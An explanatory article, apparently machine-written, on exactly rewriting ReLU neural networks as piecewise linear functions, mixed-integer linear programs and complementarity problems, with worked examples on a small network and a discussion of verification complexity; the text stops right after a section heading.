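# Exact translations of neural networks into optimisation problems, linear pieces and logic

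## What does it mean to rewrite a neural network exactly?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through many repetitions of simple arithmetic. The input might be the pixel values of a photograph, and the output a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic. After training, the constants are fixed, so each input has a definite output. Mathematicians can also write the same function as an optimisation problem, as a list of linear formulas with the conditions under which each applies, as a decision tree, or as a circuit of logic gates.

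An exact translation of a neural network is another mathematical object that gives the same output as the network on a stated set of inputs. People want one for two reasons. The first is that operations researchers and logicians have spent decades building software for linear programs and logical formulas, and this software can sometimes prove that a network never produces a certain output. The second is the hope that a formula or a tree will be easier to understand than several million weights. An exact translation may still be no easier to understand or prove things about than the original network.

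### Neurons, layers and ReLU

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called its bias. The sum is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies a fixed function, the activation function, to this sum and passes the result on. Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and the layers before the output layer are hidden layers. A layer computes all its pre-activations with an affine map, Wx + b, where W is the matrix of weights, x is the input vector and b is the vector of biases.

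The activation function has to be nonlinear. A composition of affine maps is affine, so without the nonlinearity a hundred layers would be equivalent to one, as Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*. A very simple nonlinear function is enough. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is on if its pre-activation is positive and off otherwise, and the activation pattern of an input is the list of which neurons are on and which are off. A ReLU network alternates affine maps with ReLU and ends with an affine map.

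The first translations are much older than ReLU. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) modelled nerve cells that either fire or stay silent. A cell fires when enough of its excitatory inputs fire and no inhibitory input does. They treated each firing as a proposition and proved that every net without loops has an equivalent logical expression, and that every expression of a certain form has an equivalent net. Where real neurons learn or change their thresholds, they substituted a fictitious net with fixed connections and the same behaviour, but cautioned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a trainable classifier, on the same threshold neuron in 1957. Researchers later used derivatives to train networks of many layers, commonly with smooth S-shaped activation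 functions, which fit neither propositional logic nor linear algebra. Nair and Hinton in 2010, and Glorot and colleagues in 2011, found that the cruder ReLU gave competitive results. According to Huchette and colleagues, this return to simple functions made it possible to apply polyhedral theory (the geometry of shapes with flat sides) and linear and mixed-integer optimisation to networks.

### A network small enough to work by hand

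Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, use a network with two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and no biases:

- First hidden layer: h1 = max(0, x), h2 = max(0, y), h3 = max(0, −y)
- Second hidden layer: g1 = max(0, −h1 + h2 − h3), g2 = max(0, h2), g3 = max(0, h3)
- Output: g1 − g2 + g3

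For the input (1, 2), the first layer gives h1 = 1, h2 = 2 and h3 = 0. In the second layer, the pre-activation of g1 is −1 + 2 − 0 = 1, so g1 = 1, while g2 = 2 and g3 = 0. The output is 1 − 2 + 0 = −1.

A little algebra does the same job for every input at once. The neurons h2 and h3 hold the positive and the negative part of y, so h2 − h3 = y whatever the sign of y. Neither can be negative, so a second ReLU leaves them alone: g2 = h2 and g3 = h3. Therefore g1 = max(0, y − h1), and the output is

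max(0, y − h1) − y = max(−y, −h1).

Since h1 = max(0, x), its negative is min(0, −x), and the whole network is

max(−y, min(0, −x)).

At (1, 2) this is max(−2, −1) = −1, as before. Other inputs bring out the other cases:

| Input (x, y) | h1, h2, h3 | g1, g2, g3 | Network output | max(−y, min(0, −x)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | −1 | max(−2, −1) = −1 |
| (−1, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | max(−1, 0) = 0 |
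| (2, 1) | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | −1 | max(−1, −2) = −1 |
| (1, −1) | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | max(1, −1) = 1 |

The four rows only illustrate the identity. The algebra is what proves it, for infinitely many inputs.

### Why a ReLU network is piecewise linear

The closed form always equals one of three expressions: 0, −x or −y. Drawn as a surface above the plane of inputs, the function looks like a folded sheet of paper, with flat parts, creases and no tears. Every ReLU network has this character. An affine map is continuous and flat, and ReLU is continuous with a single crease at zero. Compositions and weighted sums of continuous piecewise linear functions are themselves continuous and piecewise linear, which is the short argument in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024). (The pieces are strictly speaking affine, since they may include a constant, but "piecewise linear"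 is the usual name.)

The linear pieces come from activation patterns, which record which neurons are on. If we fix the pattern, each ReLU either passes its pre-activation through or replaces it with zero. Both operations are linear, so the network reduces to one affine map. At (1, 2) the pre-activations are 1, 2 and −2 in the first layer and 1, 2 and 0 in the second, which gives the pattern 110110. Stargalla and colleagues find that the inputs with this pattern are those satisfying x > 0, y > 0 and y − x > 0, which form a wedge above the diagonal. On that wedge the output is (y − x) − y = −x.

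Every pattern gives a set of linear inequalities and one affine formula in the same way, and six neurons have at most 64 patterns. But two patterns can share a formula, and some patterns hold only on a line or at a point. What counts as one piece therefore depends on the definition, and Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in the literature.

The correspondence also runs the other way: every continuous piecewise linear function has a ReLU network that equals it everywhere. Ruess and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, credit this to a 2018 paper by Arora and colleagues. The construction uses maxima as its building blocks. One hidden layer suffices for the larger of two numbers, because

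max(a, b) = max(0, a) − max(0, −a) + max(0, b − a).

The first two terms add up to a, and the third adds b − a if b is larger. A network can find the largest of n numbers in about log₂ n hidden layers by taking the maximum of each pair, then pairing the results and repeating. Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that any continuous piecewise linear function of d inputs can be written as a sum of maxima, each over d + 1 affine functions and each with a plus or a minus sign.

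Ruess and colleagues recently showed that far fewer layers are enough. Using a computer search in exact rational arithmetic, they found networks with two hidden layers that compute the maximum of up to 12 numbers. It follows that two hidden layers, if they are wide enough, can represent every continuous piecewise linear function of up to 11 inputs. Ruess and colleagues conjecture that two hidden layers are enough for any number of inputs.

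Their result also shows how exact equality differs from approximation. A network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as we like. But no network with one hidden layer, however wide, computes the maximum of three numbers exactly.

### Why a standard transformer is not

Large language models predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Nearly all of them are transformers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for the Llama family, whose design many other open models follow. A Llama model represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through alternating attention and feed-forward blocks.

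In an attention block, linear maps turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. A score is the dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by a constant. Softmax converts a token's scores into positive weights that add up to one. The weight for score s_j is exp(s_j) divided by the sum of exp(s_k) over all the scores. The block uses these weights to average the values. A feed-forward block handles each token separately. It applies two linear maps to the vector, passes one result through the smooth function z / (1 + e^(−z)), multiplies the output by the other result entry by entry, and applies a third linear map. Before either kind of block, normalisation divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by a constant. The block then adds its output to the unnormalised vector.

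Softmax is curved everywhere. With two scores, s and 0, the weight on the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), which is 0.50 at s = 0, 0.73 at s = 1 and 0.88 at s = 2. Equal steps in s give unequal steps in the weight, and the curve is not straight on any interval. Normalisation divides by a length that depends on the input. The feed-forward block and the attention scores, even before softmax, each involve multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input. Special weights can remove the curvature (an attention block whose value matrix is all zeros contributes nothing), but that is little help with a trained model. A softmax used only at the end of a ReLU classifier is less of a problem, because it preserves the order of the scores and so doesn't change the top-scoring class.

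Attention does have piecewise linear geometry in a limit. In *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, Su and Liu (2026) divide the attention scores by a temperature and let it shrink towards zero. If two scores differ by 1, the larger gets a weight of 0.73 at temperature 1, about 0.99995 at temperature 0.1, and 1 in the limit. If the keys stay fixed, the space of possible queries then splits into flat-sided cells, one for each key that can have the highest score. Su and Liu bound the error of this approximation at ordinary temperatures and find that it decays exponentially away from the cell boundaries. The limit approximates an attention block well, but it is a different function. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) works in the opposite direction and constructs transformers that imitate piecewise linear networks, but these are also approximations. An exact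 translation of a transformer needs either a target other than linear pieces or a smaller set of inputs.

### Equal on which inputs?

The expression max(−y, min(0, −x)) matches the example network for every pair of real numbers x and y. Most applications need a match only on a limited range of inputs. Pixel brightness, for example, has a minimum and a maximum, so a translation of an image classifier only has to match the classifier within that range.

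Suppose instead that x and y both lie between 0 and 1. Then −y is never positive, so h3 and g3 are always zero. Nor can x and y be negative, so h1 = x and h2 = g2 = y throughout. Only g1 still switches, and the network shrinks to

max(0, y − x) − y,

which is minus the smaller of x and y. One ReLU now does the work of six. Outside the square the equality can fail: at (−1, 1) the short formula gives 1 and the network gives 0.

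Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, use this effect to make networks smaller. They call two networks equivalent on a domain if their outputs agree at every point in it. For images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, the domain is all lists of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. A neuron that is always on or always off across the domain behaves linearly there, so they can remove it or merge it with others. In digit classifiers trained with a penalty on large weights, mild enough not to hurt accuracy, they cut about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections without changing the function on the domain. Most compression methods only aim for a network that does about as well on a sample of images. Even if two networks agree on ten thousand test images, they may still differ on other images in the domain.

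Equality at a single input is the weakest kind and is very easy to achieve. At (1, 2) the example network outputs −1, and so does every linear map ax + by with a + 2b = −1. The map −x also matches the network on the whole wedge around the point, but −y/2 is already wrong at (1, 3), where it gives −1.5 and the network gives −1. Infinitely many maps match at the point, so the equality is only as informative as the rule used to choose one of them. The difference between matching at a point and matching around it matters for language models, because *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) computes matrices that reproduce a model's output at one input sequence, up to a small numerical error, but not in its neighbourhood.

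### Size, questions and readability

Translations that are exact on the same set of inputs can still differ in how large they are, how hard it is to answer a question with them, and whether a person can read them. Logicians faced the same issues in knowledge compilation, which rewrites logical formulas into forms that make later questions quick to answer. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) ranks more than a dozen such forms by size and by the questions each supports.

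Researchers ask whether the size of the translated object grows polynomially with the size of the original network (as its square or cube, for example) or faster than any polynomial. A translation that doubles in size with every added neuron exists mathematically for a network of a thousand neurons, but no computer could store it.

The amount of computation needed to answer a question depends on the question. Suppose we want to know whether the example network's output ever falls below −1 when x and y lie between 0 and 1. Evaluating the network point by point can never prove that it doesn't, because there are infinitely many points. The short formula shows immediately that it doesn't, because the output is minus the smaller of two numbers, neither of which exceeds 1. For larger objects, the standard is again a polynomial bound, this time on running time.

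Shorter ways of writing a formula tend to make questions about it harder to answer. A complete list of the cases in which a formula is true makes nearly any question easy, but with n variables it may need 2ⁿ entries. A formula in conjunctive normal form, an AND of many ORs, can be far shorter. Yet a polynomial-time test of whether a further OR-statement follows from it would imply P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Darwiche and Marquis also cite a classical result that no form can keep every formula to polynomial size and still make that test quick, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which is thought unlikely. Particular formulas, and particular networks, may still have a form that is both short and quick to test.

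Readability does not follow from either of the other two. Conjunctive normal form is popular with people but bad for answering questions quickly, while the most powerful compiled forms, as Darwiche and Marquis remark, do not suit human readers. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls the strictest version of readability simulatability, meaning that a person can take the input and the model's constants and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A looser version requires only that each part have an intuitive meaning, as when a branch of a decision tree tests whether a patient's blood pressure is above 150. For this, the inputs must have meanings of their own.

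On either version, the kind of object does very little to determine how readable it is. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently readable, and that a big enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also notes that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the path from its root to any one leaf. A balanced tree with a million leaves needs only about twenty comparisons for each prediction, so a reader could check any single prediction by hand and still be unable to understand the whole tree.

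## How does a ReLU network become a mixed-integer linear program?

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities, and computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time. A network's affine maps can be used directly as constraints, because an equation such as v = 2x − y + 1 is already linear. ReLU can't, because the solutions of a set of linear constraints always form a convex set, one that contains the line segment between any two of its points, and the bent graph of max(0, z) isn't convex. A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, can represent ReLU because it restricts some variables to whole numbers. One variable that must be 0 or 1 is enough to record whether a neuron is off or on.

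### One neuron, four inequalities

Let z be a neuron's pre-activation and v its output, so that v = max(0, z). Suppose we know that z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. We add a binary variable a, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and require:

- v ≥ 0
- v ≥ z
- v ≤ ua
- v ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, the fourth inequality becomes v ≤ z. Together with the second it forces v = z, and the first then forces z ≥ 0. The third only requires v ≤ u, which holds anyway. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes v ≤ 0, which together with the first forces v = 0, and the second then forces z ≤ 0. The fourth only requires z ≥ l, which holds anyway. At z = 0, a can take either value, and v is 0 in both cases. The four inequalities therefore allow only v = max(0, z), as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) prove in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

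Operations researchers call this a big-M formulation, after the letter they use for a constant large enough to switch an inequality off. According to Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, it is still the most popular way to put a ReLU network into an optimisation problem. (A neuron can also do without the binary if we require instead that v or v − z be zero, which leads to the complementarity form.)

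The encoding depends on l and u being true bounds. If z could rise above u, the third inequality would exclude inputs that the network accepts. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that suitable bounds are guaranteed to exist only if every input has a limited range. The MILP is therefore an exact translation only on a bounded region, whereas the formula max(−y, min(0, −x)) covers the whole plane.

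### The example network on a square

Let x and y both lie between −1 and 1. The first-layer pre-activations are x, y and −y, so each runs from −1 to 1 and each first-layer output runs from 0 to 1. That gives ranges for the second layer too:

| Neuron | Pre-activation | Range | Binary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x | −1 to 1 | yes |
| h2 | y | −1 to 1 | yes |
| h3 | −y | −1 to 1 | yes |
| g1 | −h1 + h2 − h3 | −2 to 1 | yes |
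| g2 | h2 | 0 to 1 | no |
| g3 | h3 | 0 to 1 | no |

The pre-activations of g2 and g3 are never negative, so the equations g2 = h2 and g3 = h3 replace the four inequalities. A neuron whose pre-activation is never positive is just as easy to encode, since its output is always 0. Both kinds of neuron are called stable. Each of the four unstable neurons in the example needs a binary variable.

To chain the neurons, we use the output variables of the first layer in the constraints of the second. For h1 the constraints are h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x, h1 ≤ a1 and h1 ≤ x + 1 − a1, and those for h2 and h3 have the same form. For g1 they are:

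- g1 ≥ 0
- g1 ≥ −h1 + h2 − h3
- g1 ≤ a4
- g1 ≤ −h1 + h2 − h3 + 2(1 − a4)

The output is g1 − h2 + h3. Every point of the square extends to a solution of this system, and in every solution the output is the one the network computes. A network with n unstable neurons needs only n binaries and 4n inequalities, so the translation grows in proportion to the network.

### Relaxation and branch and bound

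Suppose we want the largest output on the square. The closed form shows that it is 1, reached when y = −1, but a solver has only the inequalities. It could solve a linear program for each of the 16 possible settings of the four binaries, but with 300 unstable neurons there would be 2³⁰⁰ linear programs.

Solvers begin instead with a relaxation, in which each binary may take any value between 0 and 1. This is an ordinary linear program. Every solution of the original problem also solves the relaxation, so the relaxed maximum is at least as large as the true one. For a single neuron, eliminating a from the third and fourth inequalities leaves

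v ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

This is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with v ≥ 0 and v ≥ z, it encloses a triangle above the graph of ReLU.

For g1, with l = −2 and u = 1, the line is g1 ≤ (2 − h1 + h2 − h3)/3. The output g1 − h2 + h3 is then at most

2/3 − h1/3 − 2h2/3 + 2h3/3.

The relaxation has a maximum of 4/3, reached for instance at x = y = −1, where h1 = h2 = 0 and h3 = 1. At this point the binary variable a4 is 1/3, and g1 outputs 1/3 from a pre-activation of −1, where a real ReLU would output 0. The solver can still run the real network on this input, which gives 1, so the true maximum lies between 1 and 4/3.

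To close the gap, the solver branches on a4, the one binary with a fractional value:

- If a4 = 0, then g1 = 0 and the output is h3 − h2, which is at most 1.
- If a4 = 1, then g1 = −h1 + h2 − h3 and the output is −h1, which is at most 0.

The solver already has an input that gives 1, and neither branch can exceed that, so solving three linear programs proves that the maximum is 1. This procedure is called branch and bound. The solver discards any branch whose bound is no better than the best output found so far, and splits each remaining branch on another binary variable. In the worst case it goes through exponentially many branches, but a tighter relaxation usually reduces the number.

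*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) searches in a similar way without binary variables. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, by letting a neuron's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU equation. It repairs these violations one at a time and only occasionally has to split a neuron into an on case and an off case. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. One property was that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close enough and on a collision course.

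### Where the bounds come from

The ranges in the table come from interval arithmetic, which works layer by layer and combines the extreme values of each neuron's inputs. It takes very little computation but ignores any dependence between inputs. If another neuron had the pre-activation h2 + h3, interval arithmetic would give it a range from 0 to 2, although h2 and h3 are never positive together and their sum is |y|, which never exceeds 1.

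Optimisation-based bound tightening can recover such dependences. It maximises and minimises each pre-activation over the constraints of the earlier layers, usually in relaxed form. For h2 + h3, the relaxed constraints include h2 ≤ (1 + y)/2 and h3 ≤ (1 − y)/2. Their right-hand sides sum to 1, so the relaxation gives the exact bound in this case. This method requires solving two linear programs per neuron. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) states that it works more efficiently when interval arithmetic supplies good starting bounds, and that solvers normally combine several methods. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still undecided.

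Loose bounds leave the encoding exact as long as the binaries are whole numbers, but they weaken its relaxation. If we had assumed that the pre-activation of g1 lies between −10 and 10, the relaxation's upper limit on g1 would be 5 plus half its pre-activation, and the bound on the network's output would rise from 4/3 to 5.5. Loosening the bounds in one layer also loosens those in the next, and Plate and colleagues warn that the constants can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Loose bounds can also make a stable neuron look unstable, which adds a binary that the problem doesn't need.

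### Robustness as a program with no solution

A network is locally robust at an input if every input within a given distance gets the same label. Suppose the example network classifies a point as "yes" when its output is at least a threshold t, and as "no" otherwise. At (0, 0) the output is 0, so the label is "no" for any positive t. To check whether any point of the square gets a different label, we add the constraint g1 − h2 + h3 ≥ t to the MILP. If the MILP has no solution, the label is "no" everywhere on the square. Otherwise, the values of x and y in any solution are a counterexample.

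With t = 1.5, the relaxation is enough to prove that the program has no solution, because 4/3 is less than 1.5. With t = 1.2, the program still has no solution, but proving it requires branching. With t = 0.9, the solver finds the counterexample (−1, −1). A verifier that stops at the relaxation is incomplete, because it can't decide the case t = 1.2. A complete verifier decides every case if it has enough time.

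An image classifier computes a score for each class, and the box contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. The added constraint requires a rival class to score at least as high as the correct one. A verifier can solve one program per rival. Tjeng and colleagues instead encode the maximum of the rivals' scores in a single program, with one extra binary variable per rival, and drop any rival whose upper bound on its score is below another class's lower bound.

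This scheme handles only properties that linear inequalities can express. They cannot express "any image that a person would still read as a 7", so the box of small pixel changes serves as a substitute. Tjeng and colleagues describe finding a better definition of similar-looking images as an open problem.

### Why sums of inputs make the relaxation loose

For a ReLU with a single input z between l and u, the triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph, so no linear inequalities in z and v can give a tighter relaxation. But in most neurons z is a weighted sum of many inputs, and the big-M constraints involve only that sum.

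Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, give a small example of a neuron that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Its pre-activation runs from −1.5 to 0.5. At (1, 0) the pre-activation is −0.5, so the true output is 0, but the triangle relaxation allows outputs up to 0.25. If we knew only that the pre-activation was −0.5, this would be the best possible limit, since a convex set has to include averages of points where the neuron is on and points where it is off. But (1, 0) is a corner of the input square, so it is not an average of other points in the square. The inequality v ≤ 0.5x₂, which the big-M formulation doesn't include, holds for every input in the square and gives the correct limit of 0 at that corner.

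The big-M relaxation's error can grow without limit as the number of inputs increases. In a second example from Anderson and colleagues, the neuron adds up n inputs, each between −1 and 1. When half of the inputs are 1 and half are −1, the sum is 0 and so is the neuron's output, but the relaxation allows outputs as high as n/2, or 50 with 100 inputs.

One known remedy gives each neuron two copies of its inputs, one for the on case and one for the off case. This yields the tightest possible relaxation of a single neuron, but the number of variables grows with the number of connections between neurons. Anderson and colleagues reached the same tightness without the copies. Let wᵢ be the weight on input xᵢ and b the bias. Let lowᵢ and highᵢ be the ends of the input's range at which wᵢxᵢ is smallest and largest. Their upper limit on the output is

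v ≤ ba + Σᵢ min( wᵢ(xᵢ − lowᵢ(1 − a)), wᵢ highᵢ a ).

Each input contributes the smaller of two linear terms. Writing the constraint without the minimum gives 2ⁿ linear inequalities, one for each way of choosing a term for every input. Choosing the first term for every input gives the fourth big-M inequality, and choosing the second for every input gives the third. Anderson and colleagues prove that the formulation is ideal, meaning that a is a whole number at every corner of the relaxed region. They also prove that none of the inequalities is redundant.

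A neuron with 784 inputs has 2⁷⁸⁴ inequalities, too many to write down, but the solver needs only a few of them. It solves the relaxation, looks for an inequality that the solution violates, adds it and solves again. This search is called separation. For these inequalities it takes one comparison per input, because the most violated inequality uses the smaller of the two terms for each input.

In the example network, the relaxed solution had h1 = h2 = 0, h3 = 1 and a4 = 1/3. For g1, whose weights are −1, 1 and −1, the two terms are:

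| Input | First term | Second term | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 − a4 − h1 = 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | h2 = 0 | a4 = 1/3 | 0 |
| h3 | 1 − a4 − h3 = −1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |

The limit on g1 at this point is therefore −1/3, but the relaxed solution has g1 = 1/3, so we add the inequality g1 ≤ h2 − h3 + 1 − a4. Rearranging gives g1 − h2 + h3 ≤ 1 − a4, where the left side is the network's output. The bound falls from 4/3 to 1 without any branching.

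Larger networks still need branching, because ideal formulations of the separate neurons don't give an ideal formulation of the whole network. Those formulations can still make solving much faster. Anderson and colleagues tested a digit classifier with 692 ReLUs on 100 verification problems, with a limit of half an hour for each. Big-M with the solver's own cuts took a geometric mean of 1,233 seconds and failed to finish 79 of the problems. Big-M with the new inequalities took 174 seconds, and the version with copied inputs took 890. On a second network, trained with a penalty on large weights, the new inequalities cut the mean from 435 seconds to 9. The penalty had already made the problems easier, since 73% of that network's neurons were stable within the perturbation box, compared with 28% in the first.

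The tightest relaxation isn't always the fastest, because every added inequality or variable slows each linear program down. *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) therefore sorts a neuron's inputs into N groups and chooses between the two terms once per group. One group gives big-M, and one group per input gives the ideal formulation. The choice adds 2ᴺ inequalities or, as implemented in the paper, N extra variables. In the example network, two groups are enough to lower the bound for g1 to 1, however we split its three inputs.

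The best number of groups varies by problem. For each of 100 images, Tsay and colleagues gave the solver an hour to find the small change that most favours a wrong label. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the solver solved 38 of these problems with big-M, 59 with two groups and 48 with four. For a network of the same size trained on colour photographs, the counts were 62, 69 and 85. In one set of verification problems, they were 40, 72 and 35. Grouping inputs with similar weights helped, and random grouping could remove the advantage.

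### Why no formulation is likely to be fast on every network

Katz and colleagues showed how to turn 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of three variables or their negations. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false values to the variables makes the formula true.

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The negation of C is 1 − C, which is affine. The clause "A or B or not C" becomes

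1 − max(0, 1 − A − B − (1 − C)).

If at least one of the three parts is true, the maximum is 0 and the clause gives 1. If none is true, the clause gives 0. ReLU keeps the result at 1 even when two or three parts are true. The network adds up its clauses, so its output can equal the number of clauses exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT and every other problem in NP, which would mean that P = NP.

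The difficulty is that a network also accepts fractions. With A = B = 1/2 and C = 1, the clause above gives 1 although nothing in it is true. Katz and colleagues added a small subnetwork meant to keep every input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange found that it excludes no input between 0 and 1 at all. They repaired the proof with

max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Requiring this expression to be zero for every input leaves only genuine assignments.

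Sälzer and Lange also repaired the argument that the problem is in NP, meaning that a "yes" answer always has a short proof. The original argument was to guess an input and run the network on it, but the input might need too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which neurons are on, which leaves a linear program. If that program has a solution, it has one of polynomial size. For the same reason, verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is fixed while everything else grows.

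The verification problem stays NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, and also if all weights and biases come from three values (one negative, one zero and one positive). A counterexample can be checked by running a single input through the network, but a proof that none exists may have to cover every branch of the search, and nobody knows how to keep such proofs short in general.

### Early evidence from trained networks

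NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the networks in the proof are built to encode logic problems. Trained networks can be much easier to check. Tjeng and colleagues tested classifiers for handwritten digits and small colour photographs, most of which other researchers had trained to resist small perturbations. They checked the test images one by one, with a limit of 20 minutes for each main solve. The last column of the table gives the share of images that the network misclassifies, either as they are or after some change of at most ε per pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A range means that the solver ran out of time on some images.

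| Network and ε | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs per image (mean) | Mean time | Vulnerable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit network, trained on a proved bound, 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 4.38% |
| Same architecture, trained on attacks, 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 4.21–7.21% |
| Large digit network, trained on a proved bound, 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 2.73–2.74% |
| Photograph network, trained on a proved bound, 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s | 77.29–77.60% |

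The two small digit networks have the same number of ReLUs, yet one took almost 40 times as long to verify as the other. The number of ReLUs that remain unstable within the box around an image predicts the time much better than the total number of ReLUs does. For the first network, the solver settled more than 95% of the images without branching. The photograph network was the largest that any complete verifier had handled until then, but it misclassified 73% of the unaltered test images.

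Good bounds account for much of the speed. For the small digit network in the first row, Tjeng and colleagues replaced each pair l and u with −M and M, where M was the larger of the two in absolute value. The mean time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600. When they instead computed the bounds for all possible images rather than for the small box around each one, the mean time rose from 3.5 seconds to 58, not counting the hour they spent computing those bounds once.

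Exact answers also showed how many vulnerable images were missed by the usual test, an attack that follows the network's gradients to search for a harmful change. On the first network, the attack found harmful changes for 4.11% of the images, when 4.38% were vulnerable. On a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, it found them for 39% when 49% were vulnerable, so it missed about a fifth of the vulnerable images. Specialised verifiers are now much faster than the speeds in the table.

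### Uses beyond verification

The same inequalities can be part of a larger decision problem. A chemical engineer who is choosing which units a plant should have, and how to run them, may train a network to imitate an expensive simulation of one unit. The engineer then adds the network's MILP constraints to those on cost and materials, and the solver optimises over everything together. This is often harder than verification, because a verifier can stop once it knows whether a wrong label can get the highest score, while the engineer needs the best value. Plate and colleagues report that even the best general solvers handle only fairly small networks with a few hidden layers. The solver's guarantee also covers only the network, so if the network imitates the simulation badly, the plant the solver returns may not be the best one according to the simulation.

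Plate and colleagues make such problems easier to solve by changing the network slightly. They remove neurons that are almost always off, linearise those that are almost always on, and merge neurons that switch together. In a plant-design problem with three networks, this cut the computing time by 40% to 50% and gave solutions within 1% of the reference. The smaller networks only approximate the originals, so the translation as a whole is no longer exact.

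We can also use the MILP to compress a network exactly, by proving which neurons never switch. To show that a neuron is always off, the solver maximises its pre-activation over the domain. If the maximum, or even an upper bound on it from the relaxation, is 0 or less, the neuron can be removed. In the example network, the same kind of bound lets us remove g2 and g3 and connect h2 and h3 directly to the output, which leaves four ReLUs.

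## What does writing the network as a complementarity problem add?

The MILP needs a true bound on every pre-activation and a binary variable for every unstable neuron. A complementarity problem needs neither. It describes the neuron v = max(0, z) with three conditions:

- v ≥ 0
- v − z ≥ 0
- v(v − z) = 0

The product forces v to be 0 or z. If z is positive, v = 0 would make v − z negative, so v = z. If z is negative, v = z would make v negative, so v = 0. In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) derive the same conditions from the problem of finding the non-negative number closest to z. ReLU returns that number, and the three conditions are the standard test for it. Because the conditions contain no bounds on z, the translation is exact on the whole input space.

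### The whole network as one problem

Given a square matrix F and a vector q, a linear complementarity problem (LCP) is to find a vector λ such that λ and w = Fλ + q have no negative entries and, in every coordinate, at least one of them is zero. Aydinoglu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) write a whole ReLU network in this form in *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. In their version, λ lists the outputs of all the neurons, and w lists the differences v − z between each ReLU's output v and its input z.

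For the example network, λ = (h1, h2, h3, g1, g2, g3). Each row of the table gives one entry of w, with the coefficients in F followed by the constant in q:

| Neuron | h1 | h2 | h3 | g1 | g2 | g3 | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −x |
| h2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −y |
| h3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y |
| g1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
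| g3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The input appears only in q. F has ones on its diagonal and zeros above it, because each neuron depends only on earlier ones. We can therefore solve the problem row by row from the top. For the input (1, 2), the first entry of w is h1 − 1, so h1 = 1. The second is h2 − 2, so h2 = 2. The third is h3 + 2, which is positive, so h3 = 0. The fourth is then g1 + 1 − 2 + 0, so g1 = 1, and the last two rows give g2 = 2 and g3 = 0. The solution is (1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0) and the output is −1.

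These are the same steps used to run the network. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, call this substitution "just the usual forward pass". The translation therefore adds nothing new when the input is fixed.

### Why there is exactly one solution

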